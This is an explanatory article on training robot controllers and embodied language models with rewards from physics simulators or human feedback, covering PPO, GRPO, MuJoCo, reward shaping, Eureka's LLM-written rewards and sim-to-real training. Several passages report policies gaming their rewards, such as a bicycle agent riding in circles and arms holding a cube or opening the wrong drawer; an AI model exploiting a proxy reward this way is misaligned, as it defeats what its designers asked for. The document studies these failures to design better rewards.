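# Training robots and embodied language models with rewards from physics simulation or from human feedback

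## Reward signals, physics simulators and human raters

An embodied agent acts through a physical or simulated body. Examples include a robot arm and a language model that sends commands to a household robot. Engineers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and is adjusted to favour behaviour that received higher rewards. The reward can come from a physics simulator, which calculates how simulated bodies move and collide, together with a rule that turns the simulated outcome into a score. It can also come from people, who watch samples of the behaviour and judge them. A neural network trained on their judgements then scores the many attempts that nobody has time to watch.

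The agents differ mostly in what they output. A low-level controller takes in joint angles and velocities and returns motor commands many times a second. The network can be very small. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues trained controllers for seven simulated robots with only two hidden layers of 64 units each. They separately trained a simulated humanoid to run, steer and get up off the ground while cubes flew at it. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. A language model used as a planner breaks an instruction such as "clear the table" into steps for other software to carry out. Motion generators produce a sequence of body poses, often from a text description, which a tracking controller must then reproduce under real or simulated physics. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph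 *Physical AI* (2026) has separate chapters on manipulation models, whole-body motor control and agents that decompose tasks, but a single robot may well run all of them, with a planner at the top and a controller at the bottom.

### The drawer task

The following example uses one small task to trace a reward from the first written rule to a physical robot. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) places a simulated arm in front of a set of drawers with the instruction "open the middle drawer". The upper drawer is already partly open. A rollout, meaning one attempt from start to end, lasts 300 simulator steps. The policy (the network that maps observations to actions) receives a new observation every four steps and chooses its next four actions, so a rollout contains 75 decisions.

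A rollout succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. Luo and colleagues call an unsuccessful rollout a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer has opened more than 20 mm further, meaning that the arm performed the requested action on an object the instruction did not name. They count every other unsuccessful rollout as an ordinary failure. Before training on rewards, their supervised policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of 512 test rollouts, opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent, and failed in other ways in the remaining 69 per cent.

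The policy here is a diffusion policy rather than a vision-language-action model. The network starts from random noise and refines it in several passes into a short sequence of actions, and it performs only this task. Luo and colleagues chose specialised policies so that it would be practical to repeat each training run independently.

### Reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard vocabulary. At each moment the environment is in some state, the policy picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward arrives. The return is the sum of the rewards over a rollout, with later ones counting for less:

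$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. In their main runs, Luo and colleagues gave the whole reward at the 75th decision and set $\gamma$ to 0.999. Discounted back to the first decision, a final reward of 1 is worth $0.999^{74}$, or about 0.93, compared with 0.48 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

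Giving the whole reward at the end creates a credit assignment problem, because a single number for 75 decisions carries no information about which of them mattered. Training algorithms handle this by estimating each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour from the same state. They then make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable.

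Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced, is the usual way to do this for robots. The current policy collects a batch of rollouts, the algorithm estimates an advantage for every action in it, and the network takes several passes of gradient steps over the batch before collecting a new one. Several passes over the same data can push the policy much too far, so PPO tracks the ratio $\rho$ between an action's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that collected the batch. For each action with advantage $A$ it then maximises

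$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. For a good action the incentive stops once the action has become 1.2 times as likely as it was. For a bad action it stops at 0.8 times. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way and made a bad action more likely: the unclipped term is then the smaller of the two, so the full penalty stays in force. Clipping does a lot of work. On the seven simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$. The same objective without any clipping or penalty averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random.

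PPO computes its advantages using a separate value network, which predicts the return from a given state. In an invented example, the value network predicts 0.2 while the gripper hovers in front of the drawers and 0.6 once the gripper has hooked the middle handle. The decision in between then gets credit of about 0.4, although there has been no reward yet. A full PPO run on the drawer task takes 40 batches of 126 rollouts, 5,040 in all.

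Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value network. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for language models solving mathematics problems, where the value network is typically about as large as the policy and costs a great deal of memory and computation. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same problem and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

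If two of eight rollouts of the drawer task succeed from the same starting scene, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every decision in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a successful rollout's clumsy moves as much as its good ones. A rollout that opened the upper drawer gets −0.58, the same as one in which the arm never touched anything. A rarer outcome gets an advantage of larger magnitude. If only one of the eight rollouts succeeded, it would get +2.65 and each failure would get −0.38.

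If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group provides no training signal. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as in the version for 0-or-1 rewards in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).) A policy with a 17.2 per cent chance of success on every attempt would get no signal from about 22 per cent of its groups of eight, and a policy with a 1 per cent chance would get none from 92 per cent. GRPO also needs repeated attempts from comparable starting points. A simulator can restore the identical scene eight times, whereas on a real bench somebody has to push the drawers back after each attempt.

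Both methods often include a KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, usually the policy before reward training. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and a coefficient, $\beta$, sets its strength. Lambert explains that the starting policy already has abilities worth keeping, and that the reward is only a proxy, so a policy that drifts far enough may score well in ways the designers did not intend (reward hacking). PPO for language models usually includes the penalty in the reward at each token, while *DeepSeekMath* puts it directly in the training loss.

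The KL penalty, which is easily confused with PPO's clipping, measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed starting point. Clipping compares the new policy with the one that collected the latest batch, so many small permitted updates can still add up to a large change.

### What a physics engine computes

The drawer task runs in MuJoCo, which had the most citations of the nine engines that Kaup, Wolff and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research*, compared. An engine of this type advances the world in small increments of time and repeats the same calculation at each one. From the joint positions it works out where every body is and how it is oriented. Then it finds which bodies are touching and adds up the forces from motors, springs and gravity. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's documentation, states the equation that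 ties these together:

$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{\top} f$$

Here $M$ is the inertia of the jointed system, $\dot{v}$ its acceleration, $c$ the gravitational and rotational forces, $\tau$ the applied forces and $f$ the forces from contacts and other constraints. $J^{\top}$ converts $f$ into forces on the joints. The contact forces are the hardest to compute, and MuJoCo finds them by solving an optimisation problem. Once $f is known, the equation can be solved for $\dot{v}$, and a numerical integrator advances the state and the clock by one time step.

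After each step, the simulator stores how far each drawer has slid along its rail, which finger is touching which handle, and how hard that finger is pushing. Cameras do not measure these values directly, so estimating them from images involves some guesswork. The gripper may hide the handle, and the difference between a drawer open 50 mm and one open 54 mm may be only a few pixels.

These numbers are exact only for the simulated world. MuJoCo's documentation describes all contact models, including its own, as approximations to physical reality. In its example, a finger presses into a soft material, pulls back faster than the material can recover, and presses again. A real finger would feel the dent from the first push, but in MuJoCo's model every object has regained its shape before the next contact. Which contacts are detected also depends on the software. Newton, another simulation engine,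 can run MuJoCo's solver with either of two collision detectors, and according to its *MuJoCo Integration* page, only Newton's own detector handles certain shapes and types of contact.

Physics engines also differ from world models, though the two share some uses. *A Survey* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by the source of their physics. A simulator models the world explicitly, through equations like the one above, whereas a world model is a generative network that has learned to predict what happens next. A world model may predict convincing pictures of a drawer without having a variable for how far the drawer is open.

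### Experience, measurement and verdict

A simulator can supply the experience, meaning the rollouts themselves, and measurements, such as the reading that the middle drawer is 61 mm open. It can also seem to supply the verdict that a rollout was good. Separating these three things makes the contrast people often draw between "simulator reward" and "human feedback" as rival sources less clear.

MuJoCo calculates how far the middle drawer opens, but Luo and colleagues chose the 54 mm threshold for success. They apply it to the opening at the end of the rollout, so an arm that opens the drawer to 60 mm and then nudges it back to 50 mm fails. An arm that opens both the middle and the upper drawer succeeds, so they separately counted every rollout that moved the upper one. They used a 20 mm threshold for the wrong drawer, and their main finding held for every value from 5 to 40 mm. These are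 all human decisions about what "open the middle drawer" means, written down once and then applied automatically thousands of times.

The three roles can come apart in practice:

| Set-up | Experience | Measurement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rule on the drawer task | Simulated rollouts | Drawer position from the engine | The 54 mm rule |
| Visual reward model on the drawer task | Simulated rollouts | Eight rendered camera images | A network's score |
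| People comparing simulated clips | Simulated rollouts | Video | The raters |
| Trials on a physical arm | Physical rollouts | Video | A person labelling each trial |

A visual reward model is a network that scores a rollout from camera images and the instruction. It can score simulated rollouts without using the simulator's state. On the drawer task, it receives eight frames from a camera that the policy does not use, while the physics engine's joint readings are used separately to check what the policy did. Human raters also often judge simulated behaviour. In the best-known early experiments, from 2017, people compared short clips of agents in simulated environments. A project that uses simulation may therefore get all its reward judgements from people, so knowing where the rollouts came from is little help in identifying whose standard the reward applies.

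### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard recipe for training on people's verdicts. It has four steps.

1. Start from a policy that already does something sensible, usually one trained to imitate examples.
2. Sample its behaviour and ask people to judge it, most often by choosing the better of two attempts.
3. Fit a reward model, a network that predicts how good an attempt is, to those choices.
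4. Train the policy by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, usually with a KL penalty towards the starting policy.

The third step is needed because labelling every rollout by hand would take too long. One PPO run on the drawer task produces 5,040 rollouts, which a person would need 84 hours to label at a minute per video. Luo and colleagues did eight such runs on a single reward. A person can feasibly label 120 to 512 rollouts once, and a network trained on those labels can then label the rest, though it may repeat mistakes it learned.

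RLHF began with agents that act, though it is now mostly associated with chatbots. Lambert traces it to TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions during training and the agent learned a model of those scores. A related method, COACH, used people's positive and negative signals to adjust the advantage directly. The 2017 experiments added deep networks and comparisons between clips. From 2019 researchers applied the method to language models, and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT gave it its standard form. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples to imitate, 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT by the same methods, with small changes in data collection.

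The move to language models simplified the problem in ways that do not apply to robots. In the usual chatbot setting, as Lambert explains, a prompt comes from a dataset, the model writes one completion, and one reward covers the whole completion. The completion does not determine the next prompt, so there are effectively no physical dynamics and usually no discounting. A robot's actions, however, change what it faces next. If the gripper bumps the upper drawer at the tenth decision, the robot makes the remaining 65 in a changed scene. A rater who prefers one drawer attempt to another supplies one bit of information about 150 decisions across the two rollouts, and the results of those decisions also depend on friction and collisions.

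## Writing a reward from simulator state

To turn "open the middle drawer" into a simulator reward, a designer first defines success, here that the middle drawer is open when the rollout ends, and then finds state variables that show it. The variable $d$ is the middle drawer's opening in millimetres. The upper drawer needs its own variable, $u$, and because that drawer starts partly open, the rule has to use how much further it has moved.

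Thresholds turn these readings into verdicts. At the end of the 75 decisions, success $S$ and wrong-drawer opening $W$ are

$$S = 1 \text{ if } d_{75} \ge 54, \qquad W = 1 \text{ if } u_{75} - u_0 > 20,$$

and 0 otherwise. A wrong-object failure is a rollout with $W = 1$ and $S = 0$, but $W$ also catches an arm that opens both drawers.

One threshold is often not enough to define success. Luo and colleagues also had the arm stack a red cube on a wooden block. To succeed, the cube had to be within 6 mm of the right position and 12 mm of the right height, and tilted by no more than 20 degrees. It also had to touch the block but not the gripper for the last three control steps. Without the gripper condition, the arm could succeed by holding the cube in place.

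Penalties cover the things a good attempt should avoid on the way, usually excessive force, wasted energy and disturbance to other objects. Let $h_t$ be 1 if the arm pressed on the furniture with more than 30 newtons during decision $t$, and let $e_t$ be the energy its motors used, in joules. With weights made up for illustration, the drawer rule becomes

$$R = S - 0.5\,W - \sum_{t=1}^{75} \left(0.002\,h_t + 0.0005\,e_t\right)$$

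An arm that pressed too hard throughout and used 100 joules would lose 0.20, so a rough success still scores higher than any failure. But even penalties this small can cause problems early in training. The supervised policy starts with a success rate of 0.172 and a wrong-object failure rate of 0.141, so the outcome part of its reward averages $0.172 - 0.5 \times 0.141 \approx 0.10$. Subtracting the 0.20 in penalties brings the average reward to about −0.10. An arm that never moves gets 0, so training would push this policy towards doing nothing. The designer can shrink the penalties or phase them in once the policy succeeds more often.

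### A 0-or-1 reward or a dense one

The simplest reward is $S$ alone, given at the end. It is sparse, meaning that most decisions receive no reward, and it works only if the policy sometimes succeeds by itself. In a batch of 126 rollouts, a policy with a 17.2 per cent success rate produces about 22 successes to learn from. With a 1 per cent success rate, 28 per cent of batches contain no successes, and with a 0.1 per cent rate, 88 per cent contain none. A 0-or-1 reward is enough for the drawer policy because it has already learned from examples, but it probably would not be enough for a randomly initialised network.

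A dense reward pays for progress. For the drawer, the natural measure is the fraction of the required opening:

$$\Phi(d) = \mathrm{clip}(d/54,\ 0,\ 1)$$

A drawer 27 mm open scores 0.5, and opening it beyond 54 mm does not raise the score. One of the rewards Luo and colleagues tested equals the change in $\Phi$ at each decision. In their experiments, training on it raised the success rate without adding wrong-drawer failures. The table compares this reward with the 0-or-1 reward and with the outcome part of the rule above, without its force and energy terms.

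| Rollout, starting with the middle drawer shut | 0-or-1 reward | Fraction opened | $S - 0.5W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer 60 mm open, upper untouched | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle drawer 60 mm open, upper 30 mm further | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Middle drawer 40 mm open, upper untouched | 0 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Upper drawer 30 mm further, middle shut | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Arm never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) studied the choice on a larger scale. They trained 517 policies to control a simulated human arm in tasks such as pointing, tracking a target and pressing the right button. Their reward combined a bonus for finishing, a penalty for the distance between fingertip and target, and a penalty for effort, and they varied the weight of each. The distance term was essential for guiding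 the movement, and the bonus was essential for completing the task. The effort term was optional, and they advise leaving it out unless the arm trembles or moves erratically. Testing one change to a reward can take 12 to 72 hours of training with the most detailed arm models, so the order in which a designer adds terms matters.

The shape of a distance term also matters. Selder and colleagues compared the plain distance, its square and an exponential version, $(1 - e^{-10x})/10$ for a distance of $x$ metres. The squared cost is almost flat near the target. It is only 0.0001 at 1 cm, so moving the fingertip the last centimetre to the button barely reduces it. The exponential version is steepest at the target but nearly flat half a metre away, so the arm's first movements from there barely reduce the cost.

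### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding progress can go badly wrong if losing progress carries no penalty. Suppose the arm earns 1 point for every millimetre it opens the middle drawer and loses none when the drawer closes. Opening the drawer to 54 mm earns 54 points, but opening it 20 mm and pushing it shut ten times earns 200. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 bicycle simulation by Randløv and Alstrøm that had this fault, in which the agent learned to ride in circles to collect the reward.

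Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer picks a potential $\Phi$, a number for every state that says roughly how promising it is, and adds to each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) and the opening in millimetres as the potential, pulling the drawer out 20 mm earns 20 and pushing it back costs 20. Ten cycles earn nothing.

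The general argument takes a few lines, and Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for rollouts that end. Over a rollout through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The policy has no influence on $\Phi(s_0)$, since the starting state is fixed before it acts. If the final state's potential is zero, the shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the policy that was best before is still best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

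Shaping can favour the wrong policy if the potential is not zero in the final state, a condition that is easy to overlook. In an example from Grześ, one ending gives a real reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no real reward and has a potential of 1,000. The shaped reward favours the second ending whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. The drawer task has the same problem because every rollout stops at a fixed time, wherever the drawer is. Suppose one policy always stops at 53 mm, while another succeeds in 45 per cent of rollouts and otherwise leaves the drawer shut. With the fraction opened as the potential, no discounting and a reward of 1 for success, the first policy gets 0.98 and the second gets $0.45 \times 2 = 0.90$, so training would favour the policy that never succeeds. Setting the final potential to zero changes these returns to 0 and 0.45.

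With that fix, the reward for the last decision subtracts all the shaping reward given earlier. Shaping still helps PPO because the reward arrives sooner. PPO's advantage estimates give most weight to rewards in the near future, so a decision that moves the drawer gets credit at once, before the value network has learned to predict success. Shaping doesn't help GRPO in the form described earlier, because GRPO compares rollouts from the same start by their total reward, and the shaping adds the same constant to each total.

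Luo and colleagues' reward differs from the formula in two ways. It omits the $\gamma$ and does not set the final potential to zero, so partial opening earns partial credit. Because they trained with $\gamma = 0.999$, opening the drawer 20 mm and closing it one decision later would net about 0.0004. This is negligible next to a reward of about 1 for doing the task, although it would grow with heavier discounting.

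The fraction opened has a practical weakness as a potential, since it stays at zero until the gripper has hooked the handle. A fuller version could add $g$, which rises from 0 at the starting position to 1 when the gripper reaches the middle handle:

$$\Phi = 0.3\,g + 0.7\,\mathrm{clip}(d/54,\ 0,\ 1)$$

The complete drawer reward for decision $t$ is then

$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1} - 0.002\,h_t - 0.0005\,e_t$$

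with $S - 0.5W$ added at the 75th decision and $\Phi_{75}$ set to zero. Hovering at the handle earns nothing more, however long the arm stays there.

The theorem concerns the best possible policy, and a training run may stop well short of that. It also assumes a fixed potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods whose guidance changes during training, so the original guarantee does not automatically apply to them. The force and energy penalties in the drawer reward are meant to change which policy is best, so the theorem does not cover them.

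### A walking reward, term by term

Rewards for walking are longer because walking has many requirements and the designer has to write each one down. *CARO* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller for the Lite3, a four-legged robot, and ran it on the physical robot. The robot receives a commanded speed and turning rate, and the reward at each step is a weighted sum of 14 terms.

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
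|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed | exp(−squared error / σ) | 1.0 |
| Turning rate | exp(−squared error / σ) | 0.5 |
| Vertical velocity | Square of bouncing speed | −2.0 |
| Roll and pitch rate | Square of rocking speed | −0.05 |
| Body orientation | Square of tilt away from level | −0.2 |
| Body height | Squared distance from 0.36 m | −1.0 |
| Torque | Sum of squared motor torques | −0.00001 |
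| Joint acceleration | Sum of squares | −0.00000025 |
| Action rate | Squared change from the last action | −0.01 |
| Collision | Number of colliding parts | −1.0 |
| Joint limits | Distance past the limit | −10.0 |
| Foot air time | Seconds off the ground minus 0.5, at landing | 1.0 |
| Standstill | Distance from the default pose | −0.05 |
| Foot slip | Speed of feet while on the ground | −0.05 |

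Only the first two terms reward the robot for following the command, and together they add at most 1.5 per step. The constant σ sets how quickly these rewards shrink as the error grows. With σ at 0.25, the robot still gets 37 per cent of the maximum speed reward when its speed is off by 0.5 metres per second. No term specifies a gait, though the air-time term comes closest. It discourages quick shuffling by adding 0.1 when a foot lands after 0.6 seconds in the air and subtracting 0.3 when it lands after 0.2 seconds.

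The weights are hard to compare directly because the quantities have different units. Twelve motors at 20 newton-metres each have squared torques adding up to 4,800, so even the very small torque weight produces a penalty of 0.048 per step. A joint 0.05 radians past its limit incurs a penalty of 0.5, a third of the maximum reward for following the command.

Designers seem to reuse many of these numbers. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) gives a reward for a different four-legged robot, ANYmal D. Its weights for speed, turning, vertical velocity, roll and pitch, joint acceleration and action rate are the same, but its torque penalty is 2.5 times as large and its air-time reward is half as large. Some designers record their reasons beside the weights. A reward file in *AURA* (2025) includes a comment that a narrow tolerance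 on turning prevents shuffling.

A reward may not need so many terms. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) note that rewards for humanoid robots often have more than 20 terms, and they trained two humanoids with fewer than ten. They kept the speed and turning rewards, a target height for the swinging foot, a small reward for every step without a fall, and penalties on extreme poses, crossed feet, a leaning torso and jerky actions. They also ended the attempt whenever anything but a foot touched the ground. The penalties start small and grow as the robot stays up longer, which avoids the problem of the motionless arm. With fewer weights to tune, they could test new settings much faster.

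### Reward code written by language models

Most designers find their weights by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they worked this way, and 89 per cent said the resulting rewards were sub-optimal. *Eureka* instead uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, to search for rewards in a loop.

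1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the source code that defines the simulated environment, without any existing reward.
2. It writes 16 reward functions in Python, independently of each other. Some of them crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. Each working function trains its own policy with PPO in IsaacGym, a simulator that runs many copies of a scene in parallel on a graphics processor.
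4. A fitness function, which people wrote in advance, scores each trained policy. For many tasks it is simply success or failure.
5. GPT-4 receives the best reward function and a text summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues call the summary "reward reflection". On the drawer task, it might show that the reward for reaching the handle climbed to its maximum while the drawer's opening stayed at zero, which would suggest increasing the reward for pulling. A success rate of zero would not show which part of the task was failing. The loop runs for five rounds, so one search trains up to 80 policies, and Ma and colleagues repeated the search five times in each environment.

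*Eureka* tests its method on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. Nine of the tasks come with IsaacGym, and the other 20 need two robot hands. The paper reports that its rewards outperformed those written by the benchmarks' own designers on 83 per cent of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. In the detailed results, its rewards matched or exceeded the human ones on all nine IsaacGym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. That makes 24 of 29, or 83 per cent, so the reported figure appears to include ties.

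Much of the gain came from the feedback loop. Without the term-by-term summary, the average score on the IsaacGym tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. Writing 32 reward functions at the start also gave worse results than writing 16 in each of two rounds. Most of the rewards the searches found correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and a few correlated negatively but performed much better. For a harder test, Ma and colleagues had a simulated hand spin a pen. They first trained a policy to turn the pen to random orientations, then fine-tuned it on the spinning sequence with the same reward. This policy completed many cycles in a row, whereas a policy trained directly on spinning could not complete one.

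The comparison is somewhat unfair to both sides. The PPO settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards, which put *Eureka* at a disadvantage. But *Eureka* chose among dozens of trained policies using the same fitness function that later measured its success, and there is no record that the benchmark designers searched as widely.

A reward that works well may also contain terms that do not do what their names suggest. *Eureka* prints an example for turning an object in the hand. The first draft adds the distance between fingertips and object to the reward, which rewards the hand for staying away, and a later revision corrects this. Another revision introduces an "angular velocity penalty" for objects spinning faster than 0.5 radians per second. As printed, the penalty is largest just above that speed and shrinks exponentially beyond it, so at 1.5 radians per second it is almost zero.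 The search may have worked despite this mistake because the reward still has a rotation term to guide the hand.

The fitness function also limits what the search can achieve. If the drawer task's fitness function checks only the 54 mm opening, an arm that yanks open both drawers gets full marks, and a revised reward that prevents this would score no higher. People still have to write the fitness function, while GPT-4 writes the dense reward that makes the task learnable.

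### After *Eureka*

*Eureka* is one of a few related early methods. *Language to Rewards*, which *Eureka* used as a baseline, had a language model fill in a template and set the parameters of reward terms that people had written. It performed about as well as *Eureka* on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but much worse on high-dimensional ones. *Text2Reward* generated whole reward programs and revised them from people's comments. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that these programs matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), *DrEureka* extended *Eureka* to choose how to randomise the simulator's physics for transfer to a real robot.

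Much of the later work tries to reduce computation, since every candidate reward needs a full training run. *CARD*, a method in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), revises reward code using feedback on recorded trajectories, with no new training in each round. Other methods make better use of earlier candidates. *MLREF* (2026) reuses modules from earlier reward functions, and *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the search as a tree. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes two more methods. One starts each new policy from a blend of the best previous policy and a random network. The other makes a quarter of its candidates by copying a term from one reward into another, which needs no call to a language model.

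*Act-Observe-Rewrite* goes further in avoiding this burden by having the model rewrite the robot's control code after every trial. According to the paper, this gives up peak performance on tasks that benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning.

Other methods change what information the language model receives. *Eureka*'s numerical summary may show that a term stayed low but not that the gripper kept slipping off the handle. *RDA* (2026) therefore has a vision-language model look at the rollouts and diagnose what went wrong. When the only feedback is a success rate, policies may also reach the goal while ignoring the instruction, a problem similar to that of the wrong drawer. A method in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* addresses this by splitting the instruction into subtasks, scoring camera frames against each one, and revising both the reward and the list of subtasks.

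Most of these papers compare themselves with *Eureka*, but they run it in quite different ways. *RF-Agent* ran it with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and *RDA* with GPT-5. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) used the much stronger GPT-6 Astra but allowed only two rounds of two candidates, to match the training budget of its own method. This baseline trained four policies, compared with 80 in the original, so beating it is weak evidence about what *Eureka* could do with a current model and its full budget.

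### Goals that resist a rule

A physics engine has no variable for "tidy", "gentle", "natural" or "polite". Sometimes the state contains the information needed to judge these qualities, but nobody can write the formula. For example, the simulator stores the position of every object in a room, but many arrangements count as tidy. A designer can assign each object a place and reward the robot for putting it within 5 cm, but then only one arrangement counts as tidy, and a pile of books that the owner wants by the bed counts as a mess.

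"Gentle" is easier to approximate. The designer can limit contact force, the speed of the drawer and sudden changes in acceleration, and the result will often look right. But each limit leaves gaps. A robot that keeps its grip below 10 newtons can still drop a glass from 3 cm above the table. If the designer adds a penalty for every gap, the result is soon what Selder and colleagues describe as overly complex, "overfitted" rewards.

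To get natural movement, designers often reward the robot for imitating an example instead of writing rules for how it should move. Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid to dance, lift a box and push by rewarding it for following recorded human motion, adding only light penalties. The recording includes details of style that nobody could list, but the method needs a suitable recording of each movement.

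Politeness depends partly on how people feel, which is not in the simulator state. A simulator can measure how closely and how fast a robot passes a person in a corridor, and a designer can require a metre of clearance, but the same pass might make a stranger feel crowded and not bother a colleague.

When no rule works, the remaining option is to judge the behaviour directly and learn a reward from the judgements. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presents a racing task in which no fitness function guides the search. One model describes pairs of clips, a language model picks the better driver in each pair, and a person comments on the overall winner. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of getting a reward from a language model in four domains, including simulated robot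 manipulation. Reward code did well mainly where the environment supplied symbolic features, such as object positions. Having a model compare pairs of observations, then training a reward model on its choices, was the only method that produced useful rewards in all four domains.

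## Training robot policies on simulator rewards

Once code computes the reward, training can run without anyone watching. Many copies of the same simulated robot attempt the task at once, the code scores their attempts, and an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the one policy that controls them all. Shi presents this as the general recipe in *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a Stanford lecture on training robots in simulation.

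1. The simulator sets up every copy of the scene, with random differences such as the shape of the ground or the position of an object.
2. The policy receives an observation from each copy and returns an action for each, all in one pass through the network.
3. The physics engine advances every copy, and the reward code reads the new states and returns one number per copy.
4. After a set number of steps, PPO updates the policy using the stored observations, actions and rewards.
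5. Copies whose rollouts have ended start again, and the updated policy collects the next batch.

A graphics processor suits this work because it does the same arithmetic on thousands of items at once. For example, 4,000 robots simulated in real time gain 1,000 hours of experience in 15 minutes. If each makes 50 decisions per second, together they produce 200,000 steps per second. Small controllers can therefore train quickly. Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid controller in 15 minutes, and Shi shows a policy that took 18 seconds to train on a 2020 laptop.

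Vision-language-action models take much longer. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) needed about 42 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor to train OpenVLA, an open-source model built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, to pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. *π_RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used eight of the newer H100s and ran between 64 and 320 copies of the scene. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) used eight A800s and collected eight rollouts from each of 64 starting scenes per batch.

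With models this large, the simulator, the model choosing actions and the training step all need the same processors. Giving each job its own processors leaves many of them idle, because the simulator waits for actions and the model then waits for images. *RLinf-VLA* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) split the simulated scenes into two halves, so the model could choose actions for one half while the physics engine advanced the other. For OpenVLA, this was 1.61 to 1.88 times as fast as using fully separate processors. The benefit largely disappeared for a model that outputs about 15 actions at a time, because the simulator then did most of the computation.

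### Teacher and student

A physical robot has only its sensors, but a simulator can supply anything it stores. Teacher–student training exploits this in two stages. Let $x$ be what the robot can sense and $e$ the hidden quantities, such as friction, terrain shape, contact forces and outside pushes. PPO first trains a teacher, $\pi_T(x, e)$, whose problem is easier because it doesn't have to work out how slippery the floor is. A student, $\pi_S$, then receives only $h_t$, the recent history of readings from real sensors, and learns to reproduce the teacher's actions by minimising

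$$\big\|\pi_S(h_t) - \pi_T(x_t, e_t)\big\|^2$$

averaged over many simulated steps. This second stage is imitation, so it needs no reward. For walking, the history consists of joint angles and readings from an inertial sensor. One reading says almost nothing about friction, but several in a row can show a foot sliding further than it should.

Shi describes two variations. In one, called RMA, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's internal summary of the hidden quantities instead of its actions. The other needs only one stage and gives the hidden information only to PPO's value network, while the policy uses realistic inputs from the start. The value network can use inputs that a physical robot could never supply because the robot doesn't need that network after training. In FALCON, a humanoid controller that works this way, the policy receives the current body readings and a four-step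 history, and the value network also receives the body's velocity and the force on the robot's hands.

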